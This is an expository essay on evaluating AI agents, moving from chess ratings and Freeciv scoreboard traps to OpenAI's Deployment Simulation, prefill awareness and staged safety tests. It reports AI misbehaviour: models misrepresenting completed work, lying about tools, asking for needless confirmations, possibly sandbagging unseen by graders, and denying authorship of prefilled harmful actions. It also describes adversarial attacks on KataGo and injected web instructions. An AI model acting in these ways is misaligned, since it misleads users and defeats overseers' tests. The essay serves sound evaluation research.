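A player deserves less credit for finding the best move when every other move loses at once. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, therefore evaluated up to 50 moves in each position, instead of only the engine's choice and the player's. They model a player as someone who picks each move with a certain probability, depending on how much worse it is than the best one. Let δᵢ be that difference for move i, scaled down when one side is already well ahead. The model is

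yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ / s)^c)

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The sensitivity, s, describes how well the player distinguishes good moves from slightly worse ones, and a lower value is better. The consistency, c, describes how reliably the player avoids bad moves.

Suppose a position has three moves, and the second and third are worse than the best by 0.05 and 0.5 pawns. With the values Regan and Haworth fitted for players rated 2500 Elo, roughly grandmaster level, their model gives probabilities of 62%, 37% and 0.8% for choosing each move. For club players rated 1600, the probabilities are 57%, 37% and 6%. The two groups find the best move about equally often here, but the club players choose the worst one nearly eight times as often. On real tournament games, the fitted values improved fairly smoothly with Elo rating,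 even though the model uses no information about who won.

Regan then used the model to compare players on the same positions. He fits s and c to a player's own games, calculates the average error that these values would produce on a fixed set of championship games, and converts the result to a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected average error

This removes much of the advantage of playing simple positions, because the model predicts few errors there and every player's final score is computed on the same set of positions. But some of the advantage may remain, because two positions can have identical evaluations even though the best move is an obvious recapture in one and a hard-to-find sacrifice in the other. Regan and Haworth proposed adding evaluations from shallower searches to tell such positions apart. The model also treats successive moves as independent, although a player following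 a plan makes connected choices. Values of s and c fitted to a player's quiet games may not describe how that player would handle a sharp attack.

Even a perfect version of this method would leave out the player's skill in reaching favorable positions, just as a fixed suite leaves out agent B's precautions. In the 1972 title match, Regan's ratings for Fischer and Spassky were almost equal, at 2650 and 2643, though Fischer won by 12½ points to 8½. The margins of error are around 200 points either way, so the match doesn't prove that skill in reaching favorable positions made the difference. But the mix of positions does depend on who is playing. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that games between people reach positions with fewer reasonable moves than games between engines do, even when the people can consult engines during the game.

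Move scores can still predict results when the players are similar. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, describes how Jean-Marc Alliot used 26,000 games to estimate how likely each champion was to make mistakes of various sizes. Alliot reported that these estimates predicted results between champions better than Elo ratings did. Champions mostly play sound chess against strong opponents, so the positions they face probably differ much less than those faced by agents with different designs.

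### Why engine developers test with games

Developers of chess engines used to rely heavily on sets of test positions, such as the Bratko–Kopec test. The engine gets a point for each position in which it finds the known best move. These tests are quick, but the positions are unusual because test designers choose ones with a single strong move that is hard to find. A programmer can raise the score by making the engine examine more sacrifices. In ordinary positions, that leaves less time to examine other moves, so the new version may lose more games despite its higher score.

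A set of positions also can't reveal that an engine often weakens its king's defences in the opening, however brilliantly it defends afterwards.

Developers now mostly test a new version by playing it against the old one from many balanced openings, playing each opening twice with the colors reversed. An improvement of 5 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to only 50.7%, so if 60% of games are draws, a developer needs about 15,000 games for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Computers can play that many short games, while a human professional would need 300 years. Test positions still help developers find an engine's weaknesses, but developers no longer accept a change just because the engine solves more of them.

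### When the leading score belongs to the worse position

Many games show a running score, which is a quick but sometimes misleading way to judge decisions before the end. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) tested how often it misleads. They paired positions from recorded games, played each one to the end many times, and counted the pairs in which the position with the higher current score had the worse average outcome. They call such a pair a scoreboard trap.

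| Game | Visible score | Share of pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | lead in discs | 68.2% |
| Go, small board | area count | 38.8% |
| 2048, a number puzzle | points so far | 31.2% |
| Freeciv, default rules | scoreboard | 26% |
| Hearts | penalty points | 17.7% |
| Chess | value of the pieces | 16.0% |
| Catan | public victory points | 14.4% |
| Backgammon | lead in the race | 8.1% |

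In Othello, a judge would do better by picking the player with fewer discs, because a large early lead often leaves the leader few good moves. The other scores are right more often than not. Liu and colleagues counted only pairs whose outcomes differed by more than twice the standard error, so the figures leave out close cases.

Freeciv is a free game modeled on Civilization, in which each player founds cities, develops technology and deals with rivals. Under its default rules, 55% of pairs from the first tenth of the game were traps, compared with 29% just before the middle and 8% in the last tenth. Early in the game, a player who spends on growth may see little benefit at first. Agents based on language models tend to neglect such spending. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that plan everything at once react too strongly to approaching armies and put off investments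 such as granaries.

A favorable map could also explain why a low-scoring position ends well. To check this, Liu and colleagues took pairs of their own agents' runs that began from the same saved game and compared their scores at the same turn. The run with the higher score finished behind in 22% of pairs compared between turns 50 and 69, and in 7% of pairs compared after turn 90. Both runs in a pair had the same map, so the map can't explain these cases.

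The researchers then asked five frontier language models which of two Freeciv positions would end better. The models were right on only 26% to 34% of trap pairs, compared with about 80% of other pairs, evidently because they relied on the visible score. A warning in the prompt that the score could mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs to between 32% and 38%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs labeled with the outcomes of continued games. This judge was right on 77.5% of trap pairs and 87.8% of the others. If 26% of pairs are traps, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 85%. The best frontier model would reach 69%, below the 74% from always picking the higher score.

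The labels made the difference. The researchers trained two copies of the small model on the same 3,592 pairs. The copy trained on outcomes got 61% of traps right, while the copy trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions got 39%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's own 33%. The full judge's accuracy on traps fell to 59% under a second set of Freeciv rules absent from its training. That was far above the small model's 24% without training, but not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra's 49%.

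A better judge of positions did not clearly produce a better player. The researchers used the judge's evaluations as rewards while training a Freeciv agent. With 80 turns left, the agent gained 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 when the only reward was the final score. But over full games of 120 turns, the best agent trained with the judge scored 23.35, compared with 23.29 for the one trained on the ordinary scoreboard. In the opening, the judge's evaluations were only weakly related to the final result, and the scoreboard was a better predictor.

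### Save, branch and replay

Liu and colleagues obtained their outcomes with software called CivHarness. It saves the complete state of a game, restores several copies, and lets each copy continue with different random events. To judge a decision, an evaluator can make it in half of the copies, make the alternative in the other half, and compare the average final scores. All the copies start from the same state, so neither the map nor earlier luck can explain a difference in scores. The software also checks that the same save, random seed and actions always lead to the same state.

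The average outcome after a decision is a direct estimate of the decision's value, Q(s, a). Most estimates used eight continuations per position. With eight each, two positions have to differ by about one standard deviation of a single game's outcome before the difference exceeds twice its standard error. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many continuations.

The estimate also depends on which policy continues from the position. For most positions, Liu and colleagues used Freeciv's built-in computer players, and for the rest they used how their agents' runs actually ended. Suppose an agent builds libraries in ten cities. If the player that takes over ignores science, the libraries look like wasted money, but a player that uses them well may win. In the server example, the estimated loss from skipping the precautions is 14 percentage points if agent A continues and 20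 if agent B takes over.

The same caution applies to the table of traps. The Go and backgammon results come from a deliberately weak player that chose a random move 10% of the time. The 38.8% for Go therefore reflects how that player would finish the games, and a stronger player might win from some of the positions counted as losing.

An evaluator deciding whether to release an agent should let that agent play on, because users will depend on its own later work. When comparing two agents' setups, having the same player continue from both is more convenient, but the result may favor the setup that suits that player. The crossed design described earlier avoids having to choose.

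Branching can also reward luck. A Freeciv agent sees only the parts of the map it has explored, but the saved game contains the whole map. If an agent sends settlers into unexplored land that happens to have gold, the decision will look wise in every branch. To judge the decision by what the agent knew, the evaluator would have to repeat the test on several maps that look the same to the agent.

### CivBench

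*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on the commercial game Civilization VI. A separate benchmark for Civilization V has the same name. A language model plays one civilization against the game's built-in opponents, using 76 tools to look up information and give orders. A full game can last more than 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls.

The agent sees only the information it requests. A person at the screen notices the map and the scores without trying, but an agent that never requests the victory report won't find out that a rival is about to win. The agent's queries therefore partly determine the state in which it makes its next decision. All models receive the same written advice, which recommends checking every player's progress toward victory every 20 turns.

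Models from four families played 23 complete games and won three. There was no reliable difference between the families in wins or final scores. Three wins in 23 games are compatible with a true win rate from about 3% to 34%, and runs by the same model varied as much as runs by different models. More games would be expensive, at $31 to $229 each in fees.

Andrews and colleagues therefore looked at decisions within the games. The agents checked progress toward victory only once every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, the agent could have seen the threat by checking 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them it made no check in those last 20 turns. The researchers also compared the agents' written plans with what they did over the next ten turns. With partly completed steps counted as half, three of the model families carried out between 48% and 66% of their plans.

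Neither measure shows that a decision was bad. An agent may drop a plan because the situation has changed, and a warning may come too late to prevent a defeat. Branching could test whether the missing checks mattered. An evaluator would restore copies of a game from 20 turns before a defeat, show the agent the victory report in half of them, and see whether it loses less often in those copies. If the agent still loses every time, the important mistake came earlier.

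### How weaker players beat superhuman Go programs

The opponents in the games discussed so far played normally, but researchers found that in Go an opponent can choose its moves to reach positions that a program handles badly. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In work that began in 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won most of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could easily beat the second program.

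In the most effective attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo continues to evaluate the loop as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the stones and the game. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during play.

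Such rings rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, because neither side has a reason to build them. Training therefore gave it little practice in judging them. Searching further ahead makes the attack less successful but does not prevent it, because KataGo uses the same faulty evaluations to choose which moves to examine.

The distribution of states a program faces in a game depends on its opponent as well as on its own policy. KataGo's results against ordinary players accurately measured how well it plays against them. No single strength rating could have predicted the attack, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

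Researchers tested three defences in 2024. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring, ran repeated rounds in which one program learned to attack and the other to defend, and changed the type of neural network. Some defended programs resisted known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with new versions of the ring.

The repeated rounds resemble DAgger, except that in DAgger the training states change only because the learner changes. Here, an attacker looks for new weak points after every repair, so withstanding earlier attacks is weak evidence that the program will withstand the next one. A fairer test gives a new attacker access to the finished program and reports how much computing power the attacker had, because a failed search may have been too short.

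### Judging decisions outside games

Few working agents have a judge as reliable as a modern chess engine. Developers often ask a language model to grade each step instead, and the Freeciv results are a reason to check those grades against real outcomes. The check should include cases where the work that looked better at the time turned out worse. If such cases are rare, a judge can get nearly all of them wrong and still have high average accuracy.

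Developers can look for scoreboard traps in ordinary logs, without saving or restarting anything. For a coding agent, the running score might be the share of tests its program passes. If the agent has run each task several times, a developer can compare pairs of runs of the same task at the same point and count how often the run that was ahead finished behind. If that happens in 30% of pairs compared after one hour but only 5% compared after four, the developer shouldn't stop runs or reward agents based on the one-hour score.

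Branching works where the evaluator can copy everything the decision affects. The evaluator can save and restore a virtual machine with its files and databases, like a Freeciv game, but can't reset a customer who has read an email. The customer has to be simulated, which introduces errors. Detecting rare accidents also takes far more branches than Liu and colleagues used. If skipping a backup leads to data loss in 1% of continuations, eight branches have a 92% chance of showing no loss. The evaluator needs about 300 branches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

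A game also has a fixed end and an agreed way of scoring it, whereas an evaluator of ordinary work has to choose both. The choice of end can change which decisions look good. When Liu and colleagues lengthened Freeciv games from 60 to 80 turns, the average correlation between current and final scores fell from 0.81 to 0.12, in samples of ten games each. On a software project, an agent that skips the documentation may look better after a week than one that writes it, but worse after a year.

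## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from recorded conversations

A company that replaces one chatbot with another already has millions of real conversations with the old one, and OpenAI uses such records to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method, which OpenAI announced in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation. The new model takes over a recorded conversation partway through and writes the next reply. The conversations come from real use, but the old model's replies helped create the situations in which the new model is tested.

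### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a list of categories and a grading prompt for each, and count how often each category occurs. This rate is the forecast.
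5. After release, grade real conversations with the same prompts and compare the two rates.

If h is a prefix, the forecast and the rate after release are

forecast = Σ d(h | old) × r(h, new)

actual rate = Σ d(h | new) × r(h, new)

where d is how often the prefix occurs with each model and r(h, new) is the chance that the new model misbehaves in its next reply. The forecast therefore weights situations by the old model's state distribution, which should be closer to the new model's than weights chosen by a test designer.

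Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers used a grader based on GPT-5 to check the last reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that wasn't done.

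The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. "Confirmation hacking" means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

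| Category | Old model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

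The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which it predicted would almost disappear. The rate instead tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

The researchers also compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing hard-prompt test, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard-prompt test predicted 7.

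Three of the six misses for the hard prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, Deployment Simulation scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the hard prompts did so in 16.

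A simpler approach is to forecast that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues predicted that Deployment Simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but it did not. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were correct. Deployment Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Common categories dominate this average. Deployment Simulation would have done better on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and worse by a much larger margin if lying about tools were excluded.

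The simulation-based forecast did better in categories whose rates changed more, where a good forecast is most useful. Measured by the ratio between forecast and actual rates, it beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The researchers attribute this to a fixed error in the simulation, which outweighs the benefit of simulating when rates change little.

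Forecasts of the rates themselves beat those based on hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results, and they say this test should not count as confirmation.

The summary figures make Deployment Simulation look better than these comparisons do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale over three releases. Much of that correlation arises because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for Deployment Simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

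### Where the errors came from

If an agent's own choices decide which situations it meets, old prefixes should be the main weakness of this method. Williams and colleagues tested this by running the simulation again with prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations, which existed once the model was in use. The total error then splits into two factors:

actual / forecast = (actual / own-prefix rate) × (own-prefix rate / forecast)

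The own-prefix rate is how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in the simulation when it continued its own conversations. The first factor compares real use with a simulation of the same model on the same kind of prefixes, so it measures how closely the simulated environment matches the real one. The second compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the error introduced by using the old model's conversations. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, they can partly cancel.

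The prefixes contributed less to the error than the environment did. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replies differently from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

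The factor of 2.5 also includes more than the effect of the old model's replies. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from March, so users may have been asking about different things. Rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) may explain part of this. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations would be better.

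In ordinary chat, between two similar models, testing on old situations led to moderate errors, and a developer could remove most of the largest ones through better engineering. This result counts against a simple version of the argument that old situations make a test useless. An error of a factor of 2.5 is still large enough to matter for a release decision, because when the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the true rate could be 4 or 25.

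The researchers also measured the prefixes' effect inside the faulty environment. If that environment suppressed calculator hacking for technical reasons, it may have hidden some of the prefixes' effect on calculator hacking. Repeating the comparison with the repaired software would settle this.

### Why chat may be easier than agents' work

In chat, users supply much of the context by choosing the topic, asking the questions and deciding when to stop. When the sampled message is the first in a conversation, the old model hasn't written anything yet. The test also covers only one reply from the new model, so its mistakes can't compound. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

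The main study also left out the traffic where agents do most of their work. It excluded conversations with attached files and all traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, business accounts and programs that call the models directly.

For an agent, one early decision can have a larger effect than the prefixes had in chat. In the server example, agent A's setup leads to a crisis in half of its runs, and agent B's in a tenth. Suppose that A deletes customer data in 2% of crises and never otherwise. Its actual rate is then 1% of runs, but a forecast made by testing A in situations recorded from B's runs would be 0.2%, a fifth of the actual rate. Over hundreds of dependent actions, the two agents' situations have many more opportunities to diverge.

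The evaluator can avoid this by cutting the record earlier, just after the user assigns the task. Agent A then makes its own setup decisions and faces the crises that follow. But the evaluator needs an environment that can respond to whatever A does, including actions that no one took in the recorded run. The environment is already the larger source of error in chat, and it matters even more here.

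### Simulated tools for coding agents

An evaluator can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems to find out whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes a response the real tool might have given.

This forecasting method was tested on about 120,000 recorded Codex runs by OpenAI employees for which the full state of the code was available. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the test, GPT-5.5 took over after the user's last message and carried out the rest of the task, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

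The simulator could look up a command in the original run and return the same response, including failures such as a lost connection. It could run commands that didn't need a network in a copy of the code from the time of the conversation. It could also search a database of past commands and responses for typical examples, and read from network services without changing anything. It could therefore often return a real result, whereas ADWM had to learn its simulated world from a few hundred runs.

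To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a large improvement, but a developer needs accurate rates of misbehavior as well as convincing runs. Suppose the simulator is accurate in 999 of 1,000 runs, but in the other it reports that a dangerous deletion was blocked when it would have succeeded. The judge's score would hardly change, but the forecast for data loss could be badly wrong. A stronger judge might also detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

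In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded runs and misbehaved at similar rates in simulation and in real internal use. But GPT-5.4 tends to issue the same commands as in the original run, for which the simulator has the recorded answers. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable for the agents whose behaviour has changed most. Comparing forecasts for GPT-5.5 with its later internal use would test that case better.

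OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.5* system card, the safety report for that model, estimates rates of forbidden content from representative user traffic, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasts from internal Codex work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks.

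Some purpose-built tests show a much larger improvement. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, points out that misbehavior fell from 55.4% to zero in a test with a planted temptation, but only by a factor of two or three in realistic work environments. A developer who looked only at the planted test would expect a much larger improvement than users would notice.

### New abilities, rare harms and hidden ones

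Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly. If a new model can send email and the old one couldn't, the old model's records will contain few requests to send any. Users may also change their requests once they learn what the new model can do.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then reweighting the results. This could help with rare situations in the records, but not with situations that arise only because the new model has a new ability.

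Finding a new kind of misbehavior takes more cases than measuring a known one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their automatic search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations after release. A behavior has to occur about once in 35,000 conversations for them to be confident of ten occurrences, and they found nothing new above that rate. They also applied the search to a simulation of GPT-5.1, where it would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. One success with a fairly common behavior is little evidence of how many subtler ones the search would miss.

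The comparison after release also can't correct an error that affects both measurements. The same grader counts misbehavior before and after release, and it relies on reading the model's reasoning to identify dishonest behavior. If a model hides its intention, the grader may miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. According to the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that it would probably not catch the model secretly trying to underperform.

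### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The new models wrote a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations.

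The WildChat prefixes differ much more from current use than GPT-5.2's prefixes did from GPT-5.4's. Yet Williams and colleagues found that the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these prefixes at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the results support the view that in short chats the tested model affects behaviour more than the model that wrote the earlier replies.

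Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate for six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, because those eight include the six agent-related ones. The size of the difference is therefore unclear, but its direction is expected, since WildChat's users were chatting, not assigning long tasks.

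Public prefixes allow comparisons that private ones don't. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Ranking these models by flagged replies and by Petri score gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs of models. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about behaviour under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a less encouraging explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common failures such as invented facts.

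### Do models notice replies they did not write?

In Deployment Simulation, the new model continues a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. If it can tell that it didn't write them, it may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this ability prefill awareness, because the evaluator has filled in those replies beforehand.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models could detect replaced replies in conversations. They took 198 conversations from public collections and made 14 versions of each, for a total of 2,772 items. Some versions kept every original reply, while in the others the researchers replaced one reply with text from elsewhere, usually from another model. The tested model then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited that reply.

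They scored the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen replaced reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.80, GPT-5.2 reached 0.66, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34 because it usually rated the original replies as more suspicious. These figures exclude replacements taken from unrelated conversations, which were too easy to spot.

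A score of 0.80 is well above chance but far from reliable. If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the replaced replies also flags about 12% of the original ones.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models only to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's responses mentioned tampering. On recorded software repairs, Opus 4.6 correctly identified who had written the earlier messages 52.7% of the time when asked without any mention of insertion, and 86.3% of the time when told how insertion works and what signs to look for (50% is chance). *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same line of research, also found that models' ability to detect insertion was inconsistent and rarely appeared unprompted.

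The 14-model experiment doesn't quite reproduce Deployment Simulation. The tested models had written none of the conversation, so they had to notice that one reply didn't match the others. In Deployment Simulation, one old model wrote all the earlier replies, so they match each other, and the new model would have to notice that they don't sound like its own.

### What this means for tests that start midway

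A model may also respond to text it didn't write without mentioning it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and then inserted an answer favoring the other option as if the model had given it earlier. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference but, when asked, said it had written the inserted answer. It may have done so because its preference was stable, not because it recognized that the answer wasn't its own. Either way, the evaluator didn't see how the model behaves after an answer it would have given itself.

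Recorded conversations pose a particular problem for tests of whether an agent continues harmful work. The evaluator shows the agent a record in which it has supposedly taken harmful actions, such as gaining unauthorized access, and checks whether it continues. When the researchers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier messages in 88% of these runs. If an agent stops because it thinks someone else took the harmful actions, the test overstates its safety, because in real use the agent would be continuing its own plan and could still see its reasons for it.

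The 88% figure has no comparison group, because the models seldom produce such harmful runs themselves. We therefore can't tell how often Opus 4.5 would also have denied its own actions, though there is good reason to suspect that it sometimes would. Some models were more likely to claim successful software repairs as their own than failed ones, regardless of who had written them. Others relied on accidental formatting differences. For example, the test software had added tags, hidden in the evaluators' viewer, to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text.

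In OpenAI's experiment on whether models notice they are being tested, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional test. GPT-5.2 was also the model being simulated, and it was continuing its own old conversations. The experiment therefore shows that prefixes from real use look natural, but it doesn't test whether a new model notices that an older one wrote them.

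The error decomposition gives better evidence on this point. Any effect of GPT-5.4 reacting to something it noticed in GPT-5.2's replies is included in the difference between the simulation on GPT-5.2's prefixes and the one on its own. The two simulations differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so prefill awareness probably didn't distort these forecasts much, unless another effect of the prefixes happened to cancel it. The same may not hold for a model from another company, whose style differs more, or for a long record full of an older agent's habits.

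Other tests that start partway through a run can use the same control, which crossed designs already include. The evaluator should restore the agent's own runs and another agent's runs in the same way, and check the raw text sent to the model for stray tags. If the agent behaves differently in the two, the evaluator can use other states of equal difficulty to separate a reaction to another agent's text from the effect of the situation. If the agent has no harmful runs of its own to continue, the evaluator can only start at the user's request and let the agent take every step.

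## Safety tests for agents that arrange their own circumstances

An evaluator who lets an agent take every step learns how often its runs end in harm. An evaluator who places the agent directly in a dangerous situation learns only how it behaves there. The overall chance of harm depends on that behavior and on how often the agent gets into danger:

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(act | reach)

P(reach) is the chance that a run gets into a dangerous state, such as one where the agent can delete a live customer database with no backup. P(act | reach) is the chance that the agent does something harmful once it is there. The formula leaves out harm in states nobody listed as dangerous, which only full runs can reveal.

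Here are new figures for two agents, A and B:

| | Reaches a dangerous state | Acts harmfully there | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Agent B | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

A staged test that puts agents A and B in the dangerous state would make A look five times safer than B. In use, B does harm a sixth as often as A because it rarely enters that state. For instance, A might ask for full access at the start of every task to save time, while B asks only for the access the task needs.

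Some published safety figures measure only how often an agent fails when a hazard is present. In OSGuard, for example, every task contained an added hazard, so the 37.8% failure rate doesn't show how often the agent would meet one in ordinary work.

As in the server example, the separate figures show what to fix. An agent with B's restraint and A's conduct would do harm in 0.02% of runs.

### When someone else creates the danger

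B's low harm rate lasts only as long as B controls its own circumstances. A user may paste an administrator's password into the request, an attacker may hide instructions in a web page, or a company may install the agent with full access from the start. If outside events put the agent in the dangerous state in a share f of runs, whatever it does, the chance of harm becomes

[f + (1 − f) × P(reach)] × P(act | reach)

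B is safer than A when f is below about 5.9%. When f is 10%, B does harm in 1.09% of runs and A in 0.74%. *SCARCE* (2026) develops a similar estimate for chat models, where the evaluator sets the fraction of adversarial users.

P(reach) is irrelevant if an attacker can force the dangerous state. Such an attacker may also try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of seven succeeds is 52% against B and 13% against A. Many attackers have less control. One who can send the agent only a single instruction, at a random moment, is much more likely to find it holding dangerous access when the agent is A than when it is B. The evaluator therefore needs both factors, even in a test that is only about attacks.

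### Too few visits to the dangerous state

In 1,000 full runs, B reaches the dangerous state about ten times. If it does no harm in any of the ten, the upper 95% limit on P(act | reach) is the value p for which

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

which is about 26%. B's true rate is 10%, and it would still get through ten visits without harm 35% of the time.

The same 1,000 runs support a much stronger claim about the product, P(harm). B did no harm in any of them, which puts the upper limit on P(harm) at 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore report that B does harm in fewer than 0.3% of runs under these conditions, but not that it behaves well when it reaches a dangerous situation. Lowering the upper limit on P(act | reach) to 1% would take 299 visits without harm, which would require about 30,000 full runs or 299 staged ones.

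Saving and restoring runs is a compromise between the two. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) and *SCARCE* both break a very small probability into a product of larger conditional ones, which are easier to measure. Suppose an agent obtains administrator access in 10% of runs, opens the live database in 10% of those, and damages it in 10% of those, so that harm occurs in one run in 1,000. The evaluator starts 300 runs and saves the 30 or so that obtain access. Continuing each of these ten times gives about 30 runs that open the database, and continuing each of those ten times gives about 30 cases of damage. This takes 900 partial runs, whereas 900 full runs would produce about one case on average. The saved states all result from the agent's own choices, so they match what it would meet in use. But continuations of the same saved state resemble one another,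 so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

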